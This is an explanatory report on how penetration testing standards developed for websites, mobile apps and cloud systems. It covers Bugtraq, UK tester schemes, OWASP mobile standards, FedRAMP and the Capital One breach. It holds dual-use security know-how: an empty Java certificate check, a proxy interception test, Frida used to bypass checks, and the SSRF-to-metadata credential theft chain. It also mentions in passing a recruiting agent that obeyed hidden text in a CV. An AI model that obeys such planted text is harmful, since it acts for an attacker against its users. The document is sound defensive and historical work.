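These tests required companies to invite people with an intruder's skills into their systems. In the early 1990s, many would have considered such people criminals. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman use archives and dozens of interviews to explain how hackers gained companies' trust by publishing security flaws openly and changing their own public image.

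Much of the publishing took place on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin founded in November 1993 and that later carried the first warnings about cross-site scripting. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman contrast it with CERT, whose staff processed reports before issuing advisories that could be vague. Bugtraq had no moderator at first, and its members posted the technical details. Hackers with email addresses at sites such as crimelab.com could discuss flaws on the list with staff at NASA and American universities.

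Supporters called this practice full disclosure. They argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, so publishing them gave administrators the same information and pressed vendors to fix them. Opponents replied that it armed attackers and amounted to extorting vendors. Publication also gave hackers a public record of their work, and some dropped their pseudonyms so that future employers could connect them with it.

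Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts. It gave a similar reply about SQL injection the next year. In the summer of 1997, some Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's fiercest critics. One of the hackers thought the dinner was a good start, although another nearly walked out.

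By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company then hired hackers. One of them, Window Snyder, had worked for @stake, the security firm that had acquired the Boston hacker group L0pht. At Microsoft, Snyder started BlueHat, a conference to which the company invited hackers.

The name played on labels that hackers had adopted. "White hats" worked within the law, "black hats" did not, and "grey hats" fell in between. The labels helped employers separate a person's intentions from their techniques, which might be identical to a criminal's. Goerzen and Coleman also point to the dotcom boom, fears about computers failing in the year 2000 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which all brought money into security just as hackers were looking for jobs.

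### The person, the firm and the process

A record on Bugtraq could impress another expert, but a local council looking for a tester needed something easier to read. Britain developed several schemes for such buyers. Knowles and colleagues, whose interviews covered the British market, compared them with two international qualifications as they stood in 2016. The schemes examine different things:

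| Scheme | Person | Firm | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK | Industry exam and security clearance | Test method, sample reports and team | Government rules for the test |
| CREST | Exams at several levels | Procedures, methods, staff and handling of complaints | The firm's own documented method |
| CBEST | Specialist CREST exams for managers and technical staff | Approval to provide such tests | Red team exercise based on threat intelligence |
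| Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) | Multiple-choice exam | Not examined | Not examined |
| Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) | Practical exam in a virtual laboratory | Not examined | Not examined |

The government's scheme, CHECK, came from CESG, the information-security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a predecessor of NCSC. Like the card companies, the government both set standards for testers and created demand for tests. Public bodies needed a CHECK test to join the Public Services Network, which connected them. To qualify as a tester, a firm needed at least one approved team leader and one team member, in addition to the paperwork.

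The industry body CREST dates from 2006. Its exams start with Practitioner, for people with an estimated 2,500 hours of experience, followed by Registered Tester at 6,000 hours and Certified Tester at 10,000, or about six years of full-time work. Certified Testers specialise in either infrastructure or web applications. Member firms must have a procedure that lets dissatisfied customers escalate complaints to CREST, which personal certificates don't provide.

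CBEST provides red team exercises for the financial sector. Each exercise starts with intelligence about who is likely to attack a particular bank and how those attackers operate. The UK financial authorities may supply government-issued intelligence.

The two international exams, CEH and OSCP, measure different abilities. CEH's multiple-choice questions can show that a candidate knows an apostrophe may cause a database error, while OSCP's laboratory exam requires the candidate to find the vulnerable input and use it to break into the system. Employers often asked for CEH in job advertisements, although Knowles and colleagues placed it at the lower end of entry level. British recruiters increasingly valued OSCP because of its demanding practical exam. CREST later accepted OSCP as a route to its Registered Tester qualification if candidates paid a fee and passed a further written exam, but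 testers who took this route could not use the result to apply for CHECK.

A buyer also cannot tell from a firm's CHECK or CREST membership whether a particular tester is qualified. Member firms may employ people without the qualifications, and qualified testers may work for other firms, so the buyer still has to ask who will do the work.

Under PCI DSS, a vendor of external scans must prove its competence every year by examining systems set up by the PCI Security Standards Council. The standard requires no certificate for penetration testers, although their work depends far more on skill. Whoever assesses a business's compliance decides whether its penetration test was good enough. The Council's 2015 guidance recommends only two schemes for firms, CHECK and CREST.

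## How did mobile app testing get its standards?

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google followed in October with the Android Market, now Google Play. An online shop could now put its own program on a customer's phone if the app store carried it. This gave Apple and Google power over developers, much like the power card companies had over shops. At first, Apple reviewed every app before releasing it, while Google let developers publish without prior review.

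### What a web test missed

Suppose the online shop releases an app. The web tests still apply to the server behind it, and *OWASP Top 10 Mobile Risks* (Mannino, Zusman and Lanier, 2011) ranks weak server-side controls second. But those tests don't cover the app itself, which runs on a device the customer controls.

Anyone can download the app and take it apart. Mannino and colleagues list passwords, secret keys and sensitive business logic among the things people commonly find inside. Scrambling the code slows them down but doesn't stop them, so the shop has to keep its secrets on the server.

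The app also leaves data on the phone. It may save a password unencrypted on a memory card or write it to a log, and the phone may capture the password in the screenshot it takes when the user switches apps. A web tester can learn a lot from the server's responses, but a mobile tester has to complete a purchase, for example, and then search the phone's files for what the app left.

Permissions were also new. An app may have access to contacts, location or text messages, and the tester must check whether it needs that access and whether an outsider could misuse it. Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in a web page, is more serious in an app that displays web pages and can also dial numbers.

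A browser checks that an encrypted connection leads to the right website and warns the user if it doesn't. In an app, the developer can replace that check with their own code or switch it off, and the user sees no sign of the change.

### A list first, and then a draft guide

OWASP began its mobile project in the third quarter of 2010. As with web applications, a list of flaws came before a usable test procedure. The project worked with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on guidelines for developers, which ENISA published under its 2011 work programme.

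OWASP and the security firm Veracode disagreed somewhat about what a list of mobile risks should contain. Infosecurity Magazine (2011) reported that Veracode's founder, Chris Wysopal, split the firm's rival top ten evenly between malicious apps and accidental weaknesses. OWASP's list, which Mannino and colleagues presented on 23 September 2011, was mainly about mistakes in legitimate apps. It ranked insecure data storage first and poor protection of data in transit third, including apps that ignored errors in certificate checks.

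The presenters planned to revise the list every 12 months because the platforms were changing so fast, but OWASP did not keep to that schedule. It based the 2014 edition on an industry poll, according to its *Mobile Security Project Archive* (2016), and published another edition in 2016 after collecting data from vendors and consultants. The next edition, which is the current one, came out in 2024.

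The same archive contains an early draft of a testing guide, with an appeal for help completing it. The draft divides the work into information gathering, static analysis and dynamic analysis. In static analysis, the tester reads the app's code, or reconstructs it from the finished program if the developer won't supply it. In dynamic analysis, the tester runs the app and watches its files and network traffic. The draft was meant for any platform, although it acknowledges that testing an Android app takes very different steps from testing an iPhone app.

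Testers could practise on GoatDroid, which included a deliberately flawed Android banking app, or on iGoat, which showed iPhone developers how to exploit a flaw and then fix it. MobiSec collected free testing tools on a bootable disc or USB stick.

### Apps that accepted any certificate

The best early evidence concerned encrypted connections. When an app opens one, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that links the server's name to its encryption key. The app has to check that an authority the phone trusts has signed the certificate, and that the certificate names the server the app requested. If the app skips either check, whoever runs the Wi-Fi in a café can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by presenting a different certificate, reading all the traffic and passing it on to the real server.

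On Android, the whole flaw could fit in two lines:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

Android calls this method to have the app check a certificate, and the method is supposed to raise an error if the certificate is bad. An empty method never raises one, so the app accepts every certificate.

Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012), in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, searched the code of 13,500 popular free apps for faults of this kind. They found potentially vulnerable code in 1,074 of them, or 8%. The search couldn't show whether an app ever runs the faulty code, so the researchers also installed 100 selected apps and attacked their connections. The attacks worked on 41 apps and captured data that included logins for bank and email accounts. The researchers could also feed false virus signatures to an antivirus app. The 41 apps had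 a combined installed base of between 39.5 million and 185 million, based on the store's download figures, which it gave only as ranges. Because the researchers had chosen the 100 apps, the result does not mean that 41% of Android apps were vulnerable.

In a second study, *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013) extended the analysis to iPhone apps and looked for causes in developer forums and interviews with developers. They blamed difficult programming tools as well as careless developers. Some developers, for instance, had turned the check off to use a test server and then released the app that way.

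In March 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought cases against the cinema ticket seller Fandango and Credit Karma, an American company whose app shows people their credit scores. The FTC (2014) alleged that Fandango's iPhone app had not validated certificates for almost four years, which exposed customers' card numbers and passwords. The app had passed Apple's review. A user reported the same flaw in Credit Karma's iPhone app, and a month later the company released an Android app that also had it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the complaint said that Credit Karma had disabled the check during testing and forgotten to restore it. The FTC said developers could find the flaw with free or cheap tools.

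Both companies agreed to independent security assessments every other year for 20 years, the same term as CardSystems. OWASP's list had already included ignored certificate errors since 2011, but the cases made it riskier for an American company to promise secure connections without testing them.

### Vetting other people's apps

Employers had a different problem from developers because their staff wanted to install apps written by others. NIST addressed this in Special Publication 800-163, *Vetting the Security of Mobile Applications* (26 January 2015). According to Ogata (2018), the lead author of its revision, the original defined a vetting process and an app's path through it. An organisation sets its requirements, has the app tested against them, and then decides whether to allow it. The last step matters because an app may be acceptable on a receptionist's phone but not on a diplomat's.

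The revised edition of the NIST guide (Ogata, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the first in April 2019. HSToday reported that its requirements draw on several existing sources, including work by OWASP and the research organisation MITRE. An organisation can use the guide to plan its app vetting, but the person who examines the app still needs detailed test procedures.

### From a requirement to a test

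OWASP set out standards for mobile app testing in two documents that reached version 1.0 in 2018. The Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS) lists the requirements a secure app must meet, and the Mobile Application Security Testing Guide (MASTG) describes how to check that an app meets them. The first version of the MASVS had a basic level (L1), a stricter level (L2), and a separate set of requirements (R) for apps that must resist tampering.

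OWASP released version 2.0 of its *Mobile Application Security Verification Standard* on 1 April 2023. In *Better Mobile App Security with Standards*, the security vendor Guardsquare says one aim of the rewrite was to remove checks that an outsider couldn't verify with a scan or a penetration test. Version 2.1 has only 24 requirements in eight groups, according to Open Security Architecture's *OWASP Mobile Application Security Verification Standard v2.1*.

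With so few requirements, each one is broad. A developer who learns that an app has failed "MASVS-STORAGE-2" still doesn't know what to repair, as NowSecure points out. NowSecure sells mobile testing, and one of its engineers, Carlos Holguera, co-chairs the OWASP project. OWASP therefore added a catalogue of specific weaknesses, the Mobile Application Security Weakness Enumeration (MASWE). It spent two years in draft, with 89 of its 119 entries still placeholders. OWASP merged the duplicates and released version 1.0.0, with 78 weaknesses, on 17 August 2026. Since version 2.0 of the testing guide came out in June 2026, each test has been linked to a weakness and each weakness to a requirement.

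Certificate validation shows how this works. The standard requires an app to protect its network traffic according to current best practice. One way to fail is to accept a certificate without checking it properly, and a tester can look for that as follows:

1. Route the phone's traffic through an intercepting proxy on a laptop, but do not tell the phone to trust the proxy's certificate.
2. Open the app and log in with a test account.
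3. See whether the app refuses to connect. If the login works and the password is readable in the proxy, the app has accepted a certificate from a stranger.
4. Repeat the test with a certificate that a trusted authority has signed for a different server. The app should refuse this one too.

The fourth step catches apps that check the signature but ignore the name. The usual repair is to delete the custom code and rely on the phone's own check. To retest, the tester repeats the steps and then connects without the proxy, because an app that can't connect to anything would also pass the repeated steps. Like the SQL injection test, this one needs little knowledge of the business and gives a clear result.

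A sound certificate check makes the rest of the tester's job harder because it prevents the tester from reading the app's traffic to see what else it sends. OWASP's early draft therefore listed ways to bypass certificate checks among the tester's prerequisites, along with "rooted" or "jailbroken" phones, which have had the manufacturer's restrictions removed. Testers also use Frida, a free tool that can alter an app while it runs and make it skip the check. The testing guide has since grown, and in a 2025 session on it, NowSecure's *Security Practitioner Track* counted 145 tests, 126 techniques and 116 tools.

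### The store as gatekeeper

Apple and Google can refuse an app, remove it from their stores later, or delete it from phones. Web testing had no equivalent control, since nobody has to approve a website before the public can visit it.

In March 2011, researchers found more than 50 apps in the Android Market carrying malware known as DroidDream. The attackers had copied legitimate apps and added code that exploited flaws in Android to take control of the phone. Google removed the apps from the store, deleted them remotely from customers' phones and sent out a program to undo the damage. In February 2012 it announced Bouncer, an automated system that scanned apps in the store for malicious behaviour. DroidDream led to changes in how the store operated, but it had little bearing on a standard for testing legitimate apps, because criminals would not commission penetration tests of their malware.

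XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, got past Apple's review. Somebody had altered Xcode, the program developers use to build iPhone apps, and put copies on Chinese file-sharing sites, where the download was faster than from Apple. Apps built with these copies, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, contained hidden code that their developers didn't know about. Apple removed the infected apps and promised Chinese developers a faster official download. According to emails that came out in a 2021 court case, 128 million customers had downloaded the more than 2,500 affected apps. OWASP included supply chain security in its Mobile Top 10 of 2024, but that can't be credited to XcodeGhost because it came nine years later, after many other attacks of this type.

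A store can also screen for honest mistakes. Google responded to the faulty certificate checks by letting developers declare their connection settings in a file, so that they no longer had to write risky code. It also announced that Google Play would block apps with insecure checks. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) examined how well both measures worked. The researchers collected 1,335,322 apps from the store and found 99,212 settings files. Almost 89% of the apps with custom settings had weakened the default security. The researchers also submitted vulnerable apps to Google Play, which did not effectively block them. In a code analysis of 15,000 apps, they found faulty certificate checks in 5,511 recently published ones, although, as in the 2012 study, faulty code does not prove that an attack would succeed.

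This was nine years after the first study, even though every tester knew about the flaw and Google had said it was blocking it. Automated screening has to cover an enormous number of apps quickly, and a store has reason to avoid rejecting good ones by mistake. An independent tester, by contrast, can spend days on a single app.

### A badge for independent tests

Google founded the App Defense Alliance in 2019 with three security companies, ESET, Lookout and Zimperium, to improve malware screening. The partners scan thousands of apps a day before the apps go live on Google Play, according to Google (2022).

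Checking legitimate apps for weaknesses came later. In April 2021, Google (2021) complained that existing guidelines were either too light or too onerous for the average developer and had no "compliance arm". It backed requirements from an industry group, the ioXt Alliance, that developers could certify their apps against. The following year the App Defense Alliance introduced the Mobile App Security Assessment (MASA), built on the basic level of OWASP's standard. Developers hire an authorised laboratory to assess their app, which can display an "Independent security review" badge in Google Play if it passes. In November 2023 Google began showing a banner about the badge to people who searched for VPN apps, which handle all of a user's internet traffic. Google acknowledges in *More ways for users to identify independently security tested apps* (2023) that certification does not mean an app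 is free of vulnerabilities.

That same month, Google handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, and Meta and Microsoft joined Google on the steering committee (Linux Foundation, *App Defense Alliance Migrates Under Joint Development Foundation*, 2023). In October 2024, the alliance published its own standard for mobile, web and cloud applications, building on work by OWASP and the Center for Internet Security (Bly, 2024).

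Developers now choose between two levels of laboratory review. At AL1, the lower level, the laboratory runs automated tools on the app and reviews the developer's answers to a questionnaire. At AL2, people examine the app by hand. Leviathan Security Group, one of the laboratories, charges between $4,550 and $7,100 for AL2, including one retest, depending on how soon the developer wants to start. Leviathan needs only a link to the app's store page, because it tests the same file that customers download. The work usually takes two or three weeks.

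The laboratories describe the pass mark differently. Leviathan says developers must correct every flaw rated "high" or "critical", while NowSecure's *Google MASA certification from an ADA authorized Lab* says an app must meet every requirement that applies to it. A separate company, TrustCB, verifies the certification. Certificates last 365 days, and laboratories scan certified apps at random during that time, which makes it harder to tighten an app's security only for the test. The assessment does not certify the server, so an app could have the badge while the shop's server still showed customers each other's invoices.

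Store review is compulsory for every app, but the deeper assessment is voluntary, and few developers have certificates from it. When the alliance opened its public directory in May 2026, it listed 45 mobile apps and was supported by eight laboratories, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026).

Governments have begun to offer certificates too. The Star's *New certification scheme aims to make mobile apps safer for Malaysians* (2025) reports that Malaysia's scheme has three levels and bases its criteria on OWASP and NIST standards. Certification typically takes up to 60 days. An official involved in the scheme said Taiwan already had a similar one.

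## How did cloud security testing get its standards?

Amazon began renting out computing in 2006. Its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a storage service called S3 on 14 March, according to AWS's *Eight Years (And Counting) of Cloud Computing*. AWS's *Our Origins* dates its rentable servers, EC2, to a few months later. Instead of buying machines, an online shop could start a server in minutes, switch it off an hour later and pay for the hour. Microsoft and Google later built their own clouds.

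A badly written website has the same flaws on a rented server, so the web tests still applied. But another company now owned the machines and also rented them to other customers, and settings had replaced much of the cabling and many of the locked rooms. A setting determines whether the public can read the shop's stored invoices. Other settings give each employee and each program a role, which controls what they may read, change or delete.

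### Whose flaw is it?

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers. In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider handles security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the software that runs the virtual machines, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on the service. A customer who rents an EC2 server has to patch the operating system, secure their own applications and configure the firewall. With S3, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer decides who may open their files and whether to encrypt them. A tester therefore needs to know which services a customer uses to say who should fix a flaw.

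NSA's *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) judged that the most common flaws were on the customer's side. Misconfiguration and poor access control, such as weak login procedures, were both widespread. Misconfiguration took little skill to exploit, and poor access control took somewhat more. Flaws that let one customer reach another's data or systems were rare and hard to exploit, and the agency knew of no such break-in on a major cloud platform. Rare flaws can still matter a great deal when thousands of companies share a system. In 2021, researchers at the security firm Wiz found such a flaw in a Microsoft database service, which gave them access to other customers' databases.

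### Controls and rules came before test procedures

Cloud security started with controls and a rule, whereas web testing started with a list of flaws, then gained a test guide, and only later a rule that named a method. Cloud customers wanted to know whether they could trust a provider before moving their data, and they could rarely inspect its buildings.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association of security practitioners and companies, formally launched on 22 April 2009 and published guidance for customers and providers in 15 areas the same day (Cloud Security Alliance, 2009). A year later it released the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 98 controls, or safeguards that an organisation should have in place. Each control applied to the provider, the customer or both (Cloud Security Alliance, *Cloud Controls Matrix is Released*, 2010), which turned the general idea of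 shared responsibility into a list of duties. The matrix also showed where the controls matched existing standards such as PCI DSS, the payment card standard.

In October 2010, the Cloud Security Alliance added a questionnaire to its Cloud Controls Matrix. Version 4 of the matrix increased the number of controls from 133 to 197, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Controls Matrix v4 adds 60+ new cloud security controls*. The current edition, Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026), has 207 controls, and the questionnaire asks yes-or-no questions about them. Completed questionnaires help buyers compare providers, but a "yes" records what the provider believes about its own system and does not mean anyone has tried to break in.

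The US government made independent assessment compulsory for its own cloud suppliers. VanRoekel (2011), in *Original FedRAMP Memorandum*, told federal agencies on 8 December 2011 to use the new Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for nearly all their cloud services. Accredited outside assessors would examine a service once, and other agencies could reuse the results. VanRoekel, the government's chief information officer, wanted the program running within 180 days. Services already in use then had two years to comply. Like the card companies, the government could set terms because suppliers wanted its business.

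FedRAMP published its first guidance on penetration tests on 30 June 2015, three and a half years after the memorandum and nine years after the launch of S3. It could borrow the general method from NIST's SP 800-115. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's comparison with the payment card guidance, the FedRAMP guidance mainly added an emphasis on scope and on the routes an attacker might take.

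### Testing from another customer's account

Version 3 of the guidance, FedRAMP (2022), names six routes that a test must cover unless the service lacks the relevant part or the approving official accepts an exception:

- phishing emails to the provider's administrators and managers;
- attacks from the internet on the cloud service;
- attacks from a customer's account on the provider's management systems;
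- attacks from one customer's account on another's;
- attacks through the provider's mobile app;
- attacks through software that the provider installs at the customer's premises.

The fourth is the invoice test from the online shop, with organisations in place of shoppers. The provider gives the tester two full customer accounts, and the tester uses one to try to reach the other's data. The accounts must be on the live system, because development copies are rarely identical to it. The provider must also let the tester past its web firewalls and spam filters. Otherwise a clean result might show only that a filter stopped this particular attack, not what would happen if another got through.

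If several weaknesses combine into a serious attack, the report must describe the whole chain, which FedRAMP calls an "access path". The first test must happen in the six months before the provider submits its assessment, and further tests must follow at least every 12 months. The test team's leader needs a recognised penetration testing qualification.

The assessment firm Coalfire welcomed the removal of an older requirement to simulate an attack from inside the provider's corporate network, because such tests were hard to coordinate. But the intruders at Heartland had started on the corporate network and spent months finding a way to the payment systems. FedRAMP still lists a breach of the corporate network among the threats that assessors should consider, so a good assessor can still include the attack in the plan.

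Qualifications for cloud specialists also began with general knowledge. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and the training body (ISC)² introduced a certification in April 2015, but it covered cloud security in general and did not require candidates to break into a system. The CSA published a playbook for cloud penetration testing in 2019, and GIAC, a certification body associated with the training company SANS, later added an exam for cloud penetration testers.

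### Permission from the provider

A shop can authorise an attack on its own website, but not on the Amazon machines that host it. A customer's tester looks much like a criminal to AWS, and a test that floods a server with traffic may slow down other customers' services on the same hardware. AWS therefore used to require customers to request permission before each test.

Auth0's *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom* describes how this affected one customer. Auth0, which runs login systems for other companies, had more than 120 AWS accounts. Its security team had to apply, wait for approval and then scan everything within the allotted time. The team therefore scanned only monthly or quarterly, although companies like Auth0 might change their software much more often.

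Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests of customers' resources on its Azure cloud in June 2017. AWS replaced individual approval with standing rules by early March 2019. At that point, AWS allowed customers to test their own resources on eight groups of services, including EC2 servers and several databases, without asking first. The main conditions were:

- Customers could not test AWS's own infrastructure or the services themselves.
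- They could not flood a system with traffic or simulate such an attack.
- They had to report any flaw they found in an AWS product within 24 hours of finishing.
- They were liable for damage to AWS or its other customers.

Red team exercises and other simulated events still needed approval, which could take a week or more. AWS also told testers to check who owned each internet address just before they started. Cloud addresses pass from one customer to the next, so a tester using last month's list may attack another customer's system.

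AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* still says that customers may generally test listed services without prior approval. Google does not ask its cloud customers for notice either. FedRAMP requires documented permission to test anything a third party owns, and the provider must get that permission.

Auth0 soon built a tool that found its public addresses and scanned them continuously. The tool collected more than 3,800 addresses in the first week. Before that, the company had trouble keeping track of what it exposed to the internet, and a penetration test can't cover a server that nobody knows about.

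### The open buckets

The most common cloud security embarrassment of the late 2010s was stored data that strangers could read without hacking. Many customers had set their S3 buckets, the containers that hold files, to allow this. NSA cites a large defence contractor that exposed sensitive data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, along with login credentials, in May 2017. That September, a researcher found US Central Command data open to every user of the public cloud. One S3 option gave access to any "authenticated" user, meaning anyone who had opened an AWS account, which any member of the public could do, but customers could easily misread it as covering only their own staff.

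Azure had similar trouble in December 2019, when a misconfiguration exposed about 250 million of Microsoft's own customer support records. Redmond Magazine's *NSA Updates Cloud Security Guidance* (2020) points out that Microsoft disclosed this on 22 January 2020, the date printed on NSA's guidance. Microsoft sells the cloud it misconfigured, so lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. NSA also blames how quickly providers add features, each with its own settings.

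A tester can report an open cloud storage bucket in a few lines. The tester requests a file without logging in and receives it, the owner makes the bucket private, and the tester repeats the request to check the fix. The hard part is finding one wrong setting among thousands before a stranger does.

AWS responded in November 2018 by adding a master switch that blocks public access to a customer's buckets, regardless of their individual settings. Since April 2023 the switch has been on by default for new buckets. The default protects customers who never commission a test, but it doesn't protect a bucket whose owner has turned the switch off.

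### Settings that a program can check

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes "benchmarks", which are lists of recommended settings for particular products. Its first benchmark for AWS appeared in February 2016, and versions for Azure and Google Cloud followed in 2018. The NSA recommends the benchmarks to cloud administrators.

Each recommendation comes with a reason, a way to check the setting and a way to correct it. For the shop's invoices, the check might be one command:

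```
aws s3api get-public-access-block --bucket shop-invoices
```

The answer should list four settings, all `true`. The tester investigates any that are `false`. The provider's own interface reports the settings directly, whereas a web scanner has to infer a flaw from how a site responds. Repeating the check gives the same result until somebody changes a setting.

A program can run hundreds of such checks across every account a company owns. Prowler, a free tool, began as a script for the AWS benchmark, and in 2019 AWS launched Security Hub, which runs CIS checks automatically. Many companies also describe their servers and permissions in files that the cloud platform uses to create them. A checker can read those files and flag an open storage bucket before it is created.

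Automation also suited the cloud because cloud systems change quickly. An annual test of a company's own data centre might stay roughly accurate for months, but a cloud customer may replace most of its servers in a week, and any administrator with the right permissions can make a storage bucket public the day after a test. AI agents pose a similar problem whenever a vendor updates the model behind them.

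### Capital One: private buckets, encrypted data

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications in S3. In March 2019 an intruder copied data on about 106 million people. The bank learned of it in July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data seemed to have leaked on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Prosecutors charged Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, and a jury convicted her in 2022. The security vendor Alert Logic reports that the indictment also covered intrusions at thirty other organisations.

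The attack, as public accounts describe it, had four steps:

1. Capital One had misconfigured an open-source web firewall on one of its rented servers. The intruder sent the server a request that made it fetch an address of the intruder's choosing. Testers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).
2. The chosen address belonged to AWS's metadata service, which gives each virtual machine information about itself and answers only that machine. This information includes temporary credentials for the machine's role. The server fetched the credentials and passed them to the intruder.
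3. The intruder used the credentials to ask S3 for a list of the bank's buckets. There were more than 700.
4. The role also had permission to read many of them, so the intruder copied their contents.

The firewall was a confused deputy, like the recruiting agent that obeyed hidden text in a CV. Its role gave it far too much access, including to credit card applications, which a firewall has little reason to read.

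A checklist of settings would have missed much of this, because the buckets were private and the data were encrypted. The stolen access also let the intruder decrypt the data. Giving a server a role is good practice, since the alternative is to store a password on it. A checker can flag a role that can read 700 buckets, but someone who knows the system has to decide whether it should. A penetration tester who found the SSRF flaw would probably have tried the metadata service next and reported the whole chain.

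Amazon said that AWS "was not compromised in any way", which was true under the shared responsibility model. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren still asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it had known about this kind of attack and that its competitors had already made the attack harder to carry out on their services. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services required a special header in each request, which an intruder using SSRF often can't add.

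In November 2019 AWS released a second version of its metadata service, which requires a program to get a token through a different type of request and then send that token with each later request. Most SSRF flaws let an intruder control only the address of a request, so the intruder can't complete both steps. But AWS left the old version available, and customers had to switch it off themselves. CIS later added that step to its AWS benchmark, so a program can now check whether an account is exposed to one part of the Capital One attack.

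The bank had expected costs of $100 million to $150 million, including customer notification and credit monitoring, according to Alert Logic. Although it rented the machines, it was still responsible for how it used them, and in August 2020 its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it another $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving important systems to the cloud.

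OWASP also added a test for SSRF to version 4.2 of its web testing guide, in December 2020, and gave the flaw its own category in the 2021 Top 10. The 2025 edition of the Top 10 moved it into broken access control. Researchers had known about SSRF for years before the Capital One breach, so the breach can't fully explain these changes, but it gave testers a costly example to show their clients.

### From a yearly test to checks every three days

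FedRAMP is now reorganising its whole scheme around automatic evidence. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) set out security capabilities that assessors could often confirm from a system's technical configuration. After pilots, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the 20x route to providers generally. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the older Rev5 route after 11 June 2027.

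FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers in the 20x scheme to verify the state of their machines every seven days at one certification level and every three days at the next level up. These rules become compulsory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP admits that its earlier guidance on scanning and monitoring concentrated on published software flaws and neglected other weaknesses. An open bucket is one such weakness, because it can occur without any flaw in the software.

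Penetration testing remains in the new rules as one of several techniques, alongside scanning, bug bounties and automated tests of controls. According to the consultancy Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, providers now set the scope and frequency of their penetration tests themselves, whereas the old guidance imposed a list of attack routes. Elevate advises them to test at least once a year and again after major changes. Elevate sells that advice, but a provider that chooses its own scope can indeed leave out the part most likely to fail.

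The new rules also say that providers should not weaken a system's security to make testing easier, whereas the 2022 guidance required providers to let testers past the firewalls. A test with the firewalls up is closer to what an outside attacker would face, but it may reveal less about the weaknesses behind them.

Frequent checks can confirm that hundreds of known settings are still correct, which no human tester would do every three days. But they can't distinguish a public bucket of the shop's product photographs from one of its invoices unless somebody has labelled the bucket. They also can't find a flaw in the shop's own code that lets one customer open another's order.

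The amount of human testing that should accompany the automatic checks is still unsettled. In FedRAMP's review of the second 20x pilot, participants were glad to stop rushing to finish paperwork before an audit, but assessors said it was unclear how deeply to test and how much of the system to cover.

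## Did the standards and certificates make systems safer?

By the late 2010s, testers of websites, mobile apps and cloud systems had public lists of flaws, written procedures, free tools, professional exams and rules that brought them customers. Evidence that these reduced harm is hard to find. Knowles and colleagues reviewed the academic literature in 2016 and found no empirical study of how well penetration testing works in practice.

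The ideal study would compare break-ins at similar organisations, only some of which commissioned tests. This would be hard to do because companies that buy tests probably have more money and more to steal than those that don't, and many victims never discover a break-in or keep quiet about it. The available evidence is less direct and covers what buyers received, how much testers and tools differ, what certification missed and whether one well-known flaw has become rarer.

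### What buyers of tests received

Of the 54 people Knowles and colleagues interviewed, 32 worked for testing firms and 15 for clients, which ranged from businesses with fewer than ten staff to a financial institution. Nine, including two of those from testing firms, represented coordinating bodies such as CREST. The researchers worked with the British Standards Institution (BSI), where one of them was employed. BSI publishes standards, so it stood to gain from a finding that the market needed more of them.

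Firms put together their own methods from published ones and wanted the freedom to adapt them to each client. None followed just one published methodology. Sixteen of the 32 testing staff mentioned OWASP in general terms, but only three named its Testing Guide. Ten mentioned the OSSTMM, Pete Herzog's open manual, and six mentioned the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. One described their firm's method as "Whatever's available". Many had never heard of OWASP's verification standard, and the two who had tested against it did so because a client asked. Two firms citing the same guide might therefore do quite different work, though that doesn't make their tests bad.

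They also disagreed about how far a test should go. Some firms did not exploit flaws by default. For SQL injection, they might type a single apostrophe, see a database error and stop, although the error only suggests a flaw. One firm judged whether an attack was feasible "on the balance of probability". Some clients gave testers a login and had them continue as if they had broken in. Many clients disliked having flaws exploited, and some firms said short engagements left no time to test an exploit thoroughly before using it.

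Buyers found it hard to tell these services apart, even when the firms had CHECK or CREST approval. One client said you almost needed to be an expert to hire an expert. The firms complained that clients chose mainly on price, and one said clients just wanted "a tick in the box".

Several public bodies that needed a CHECK test to join the government's network said other organisations deliberately kept the scope narrow because the scheme penalised them for whatever the testers found. Two CHECK firms had heard the same. These accounts are hearsay, and one client preferred a wide scope because one broad test cost less than two separate ones. Still, penalising organisations for what testers find gives them a reason to show the testers less.

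The reports varied too. One client was "very impressed", while another said reports were often just a scanner's output saved as a PDF. Small clients were the most satisfied, and large ones, which typically had more in-house IT staff, noticed the most variation. Small clients were probably more satisfied because they had less to compare the reports with, although they may have received better ones.

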